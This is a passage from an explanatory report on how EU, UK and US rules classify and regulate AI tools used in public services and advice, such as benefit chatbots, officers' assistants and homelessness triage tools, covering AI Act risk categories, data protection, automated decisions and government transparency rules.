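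| Giving a benefit officer a fact from the file, such as the applicant's age | Exempt |
| Translating an application | Exempt |
| Summarising an interview for an officer who was there and can check the summary | Exempt |
| Matching people to suitable support services using anonymised data | Not covered |
| Identifying which office should assess an application | Not covered |
| Transcribing emergency calls | Not covered |

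The exempt uses fall within a high-risk area but involve only a narrow or preparatory task. The law firm ADVANT Nctm explains that such a system must not materially influence the outcome of the decision. A system that profiles people, using their data to evaluate or predict things about them, can't be exempt.

A system can be high-risk even if a human makes the final decision. Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, notes that human involvement doesn't affect the classification because it doesn't change what the system is for. The Commission gives the legal-questions chatbot as an example of a high-risk system, even though an officer remains responsible for every decision. The experiment with Los Angeles caseworkers supports this approach, since their answers got much worse when the chatbot was wrong.

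The guidelines are less clear about a public chatbot that tells someone they probably qualify for a benefit. This could count as evaluating eligibility, and the Commission considers a system that does so high-risk even if it never grants anything. But under the guidelines, a system that explains a loan application form, or tells applicants how an answer may affect their chance of approval, isn't high-risk if it plays no part in the lender's assessment. By the same logic, a chatbot that helps people decide whether to apply for a benefit probably isn't high-risk unless the agency uses its results. The guidelines are still a draft and wouldn't be binding even in final form, so a service running such a chatbot should get legal advice.

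None of the high-risk duties for these uses apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The National Law Review reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July and moved the start to 2 December 2027, a date also given by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. Rules for some other systems start later, and European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, puts the Act's full effect in 2028.

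A service that buys a tool now will probably still be using it in December 2027. It would be sensible to find out the tool's category before signing the contract, because logs and test records are hard to create afterwards.

Transparency rules do apply, and have since 2 August 2026. They should help people recognise when they are dealing with an AI system, according to Piñeiro (2026), in *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores*. They cover any public chatbot, however low its risk. The amendment also softened the duty on staff training. Organisations must take measures to help their staff learn enough about AI, but no longer have to ensure that they do.

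### Personal data and automated decisions

The GDPR, the European data protection law, applies whatever a tool's category under the AI Act. It restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Such decisions are generally allowed only if the person explicitly consents, a law authorises them, or a contract requires them, and there must be safeguards such as the chance to have a human review the decision.

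A tool can fall under this rule without formally making the decision. In 2023 the EU's highest court held that a credit score calculated by a German company was itself an automated decision if a bank relied heavily on it when deciding whether to lend. A triage score could count as a decision in the same way. If staff never reach the cases at the bottom of the list, those people are in effect denied help because of their scores, even though no one has formally refused them.

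The UK has relaxed its version of the rule. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations can make most significant decisions automatically as long as they tell the people affected, let them challenge the decision and provide human review on request. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data. Merely approving whatever the computer suggests doesn't count as meaningful human involvement.

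Sensitive data includes information about health, ethnic origin, religion and sexual orientation. An advice service can hardly avoid receiving it, since someone explaining why they missed a rent payment may well mention an illness. The service needs a specific legal ground to process this information, and will usually have to assess the risks in writing before it launches the tool. It also has to know where the messages go, since the model's supplier may store them in another country. Removing personal details, as Annie does, reduces the risk.

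Data protection can also conflict with fairness. To find out whether a tool works worse for disabled people or an ethnic minority, a service needs to know who belongs to those groups. Developers of high-risk systems could already use sensitive data to detect and correct bias under strict conditions. The EU's 2026 amendment extends this permission to organisations that use such systems and to those that develop or use other AI systems. They may use sensitive data only exceptionally and where strictly necessary, so a service should first check whether test questions written from different people's points of view would be enough.

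The United States has no general law like the GDPR. Separate rules protect certain information, such as health records and the information in SNAP applications. A charity outside those rules may have few legal duties about what its chatbot collects. It still has good reason to limit what it collects, because a tenant who fears that the conversation will reach their landlord or the immigration authorities won't describe the problem honestly.

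### Government rules in the US and UK

US federal agencies must follow memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It applies stricter rules to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal or other significant effect on people's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system and assess its impact before using it. It must also monitor the system, train its operators, and let people affected by a decision seek human review and appeal. Agencies had a year to bring their systems into compliance or stop using them, although senior officials can grant waivers.

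A chatbot that only provides information, as America.gov does now, probably isn't high-impact. That could change when it starts to handle applications, if its output determines who gets a benefit. The memorandum doesn't cover charities or the state agencies that run SNAP and unemployment benefits, so the tools that people in the most urgent need are likely to use may fall under state rules or none.

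The UK has no general AI law, but central government departments must publish a record of any algorithmic tool that interacts directly with the public or significantly influences decisions about people. DSIT has published one for GOV.UK Chat, for example. Other services can use these records to see how a tool works before they copy it. The government's *AI Playbook* of February 2025 sets out ten principles for public bodies, including meaningful human control.

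UK equality law requires public bodies to consider how their policies affect people of different races, sexes and other protected groups. In a 2020 case about facial recognition, the Court of Appeal ruled that a police force had broken this duty because it had never checked whether the software was biased. A council that buys a triage tool must make reasonable efforts to find out whether it is fair, rather than rely on the supplier's assurance.

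### Classifying three tools

The following tools are invented but similar to ones that services already use or are testing. The first is a housing charity's public chatbot, which explains official guidance and refers people to advisers. The second answers benefit officers' legal questions about particular applications. The third is a council tool that ranks requests for homelessness help by urgency.

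| Rules | Charity chatbot | Benefit officers' assistant | Council triage tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Probably not high-risk, but must make clear that it is AI | High-risk from December 2027 | Probably high-risk from December 2027 |
| EU and UK data protection | Sensitive data likely | Sensitive data likely; the officer must really decide | Sensitive data likely; may count as an automated decision if nobody reviews low-ranked cases |
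| US licensing of lawyers | Safe if it gives general information; riskier if it judges a tenant's case | Rarely a problem, because the agency applies its own rules | Rarely a problem, because it gives no legal advice |
| US federal memorandum | Doesn't apply | High-impact if a federal agency uses it as a principal basis for decisions | Doesn't apply to local government |
| UK public records of AI tools | Voluntary | Required in central government | Voluntary for councils |

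Small changes can move a tool into another category. The charity's chatbot becomes high-risk if the government pays the charity to decide who gets emergency housing grants and the chatbot screens the applicants, because it is then evaluating eligibility on behalf of a public authority. The officers' assistant becomes exempt if it only finds facts in the file. The council tool would fall outside the high-risk category if it only chose which team should handle a request, without affecting how soon anyone got help.

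The same software can also fall into different categories depending on which organisation uses it. Caddy answers advisers' questions at a charity that doesn't decide who gets benefits, so in the EU it would probably not be high-risk. If a benefit office used it to answer the same questions about people's applications, it probably would be high-risk.

This makes sense as a way to control decisions by public authorities, but it doesn't match the harm a wrong answer can do. The charity has fewer legal duties for its chatbot, even though someone the chatbot wrongly discourages from applying has no decision to appeal. A charity can voluntarily reduce this gap by saving a dated copy of each answer for the user and testing answers on serious topics as strictly as it would have to test a high-risk system.
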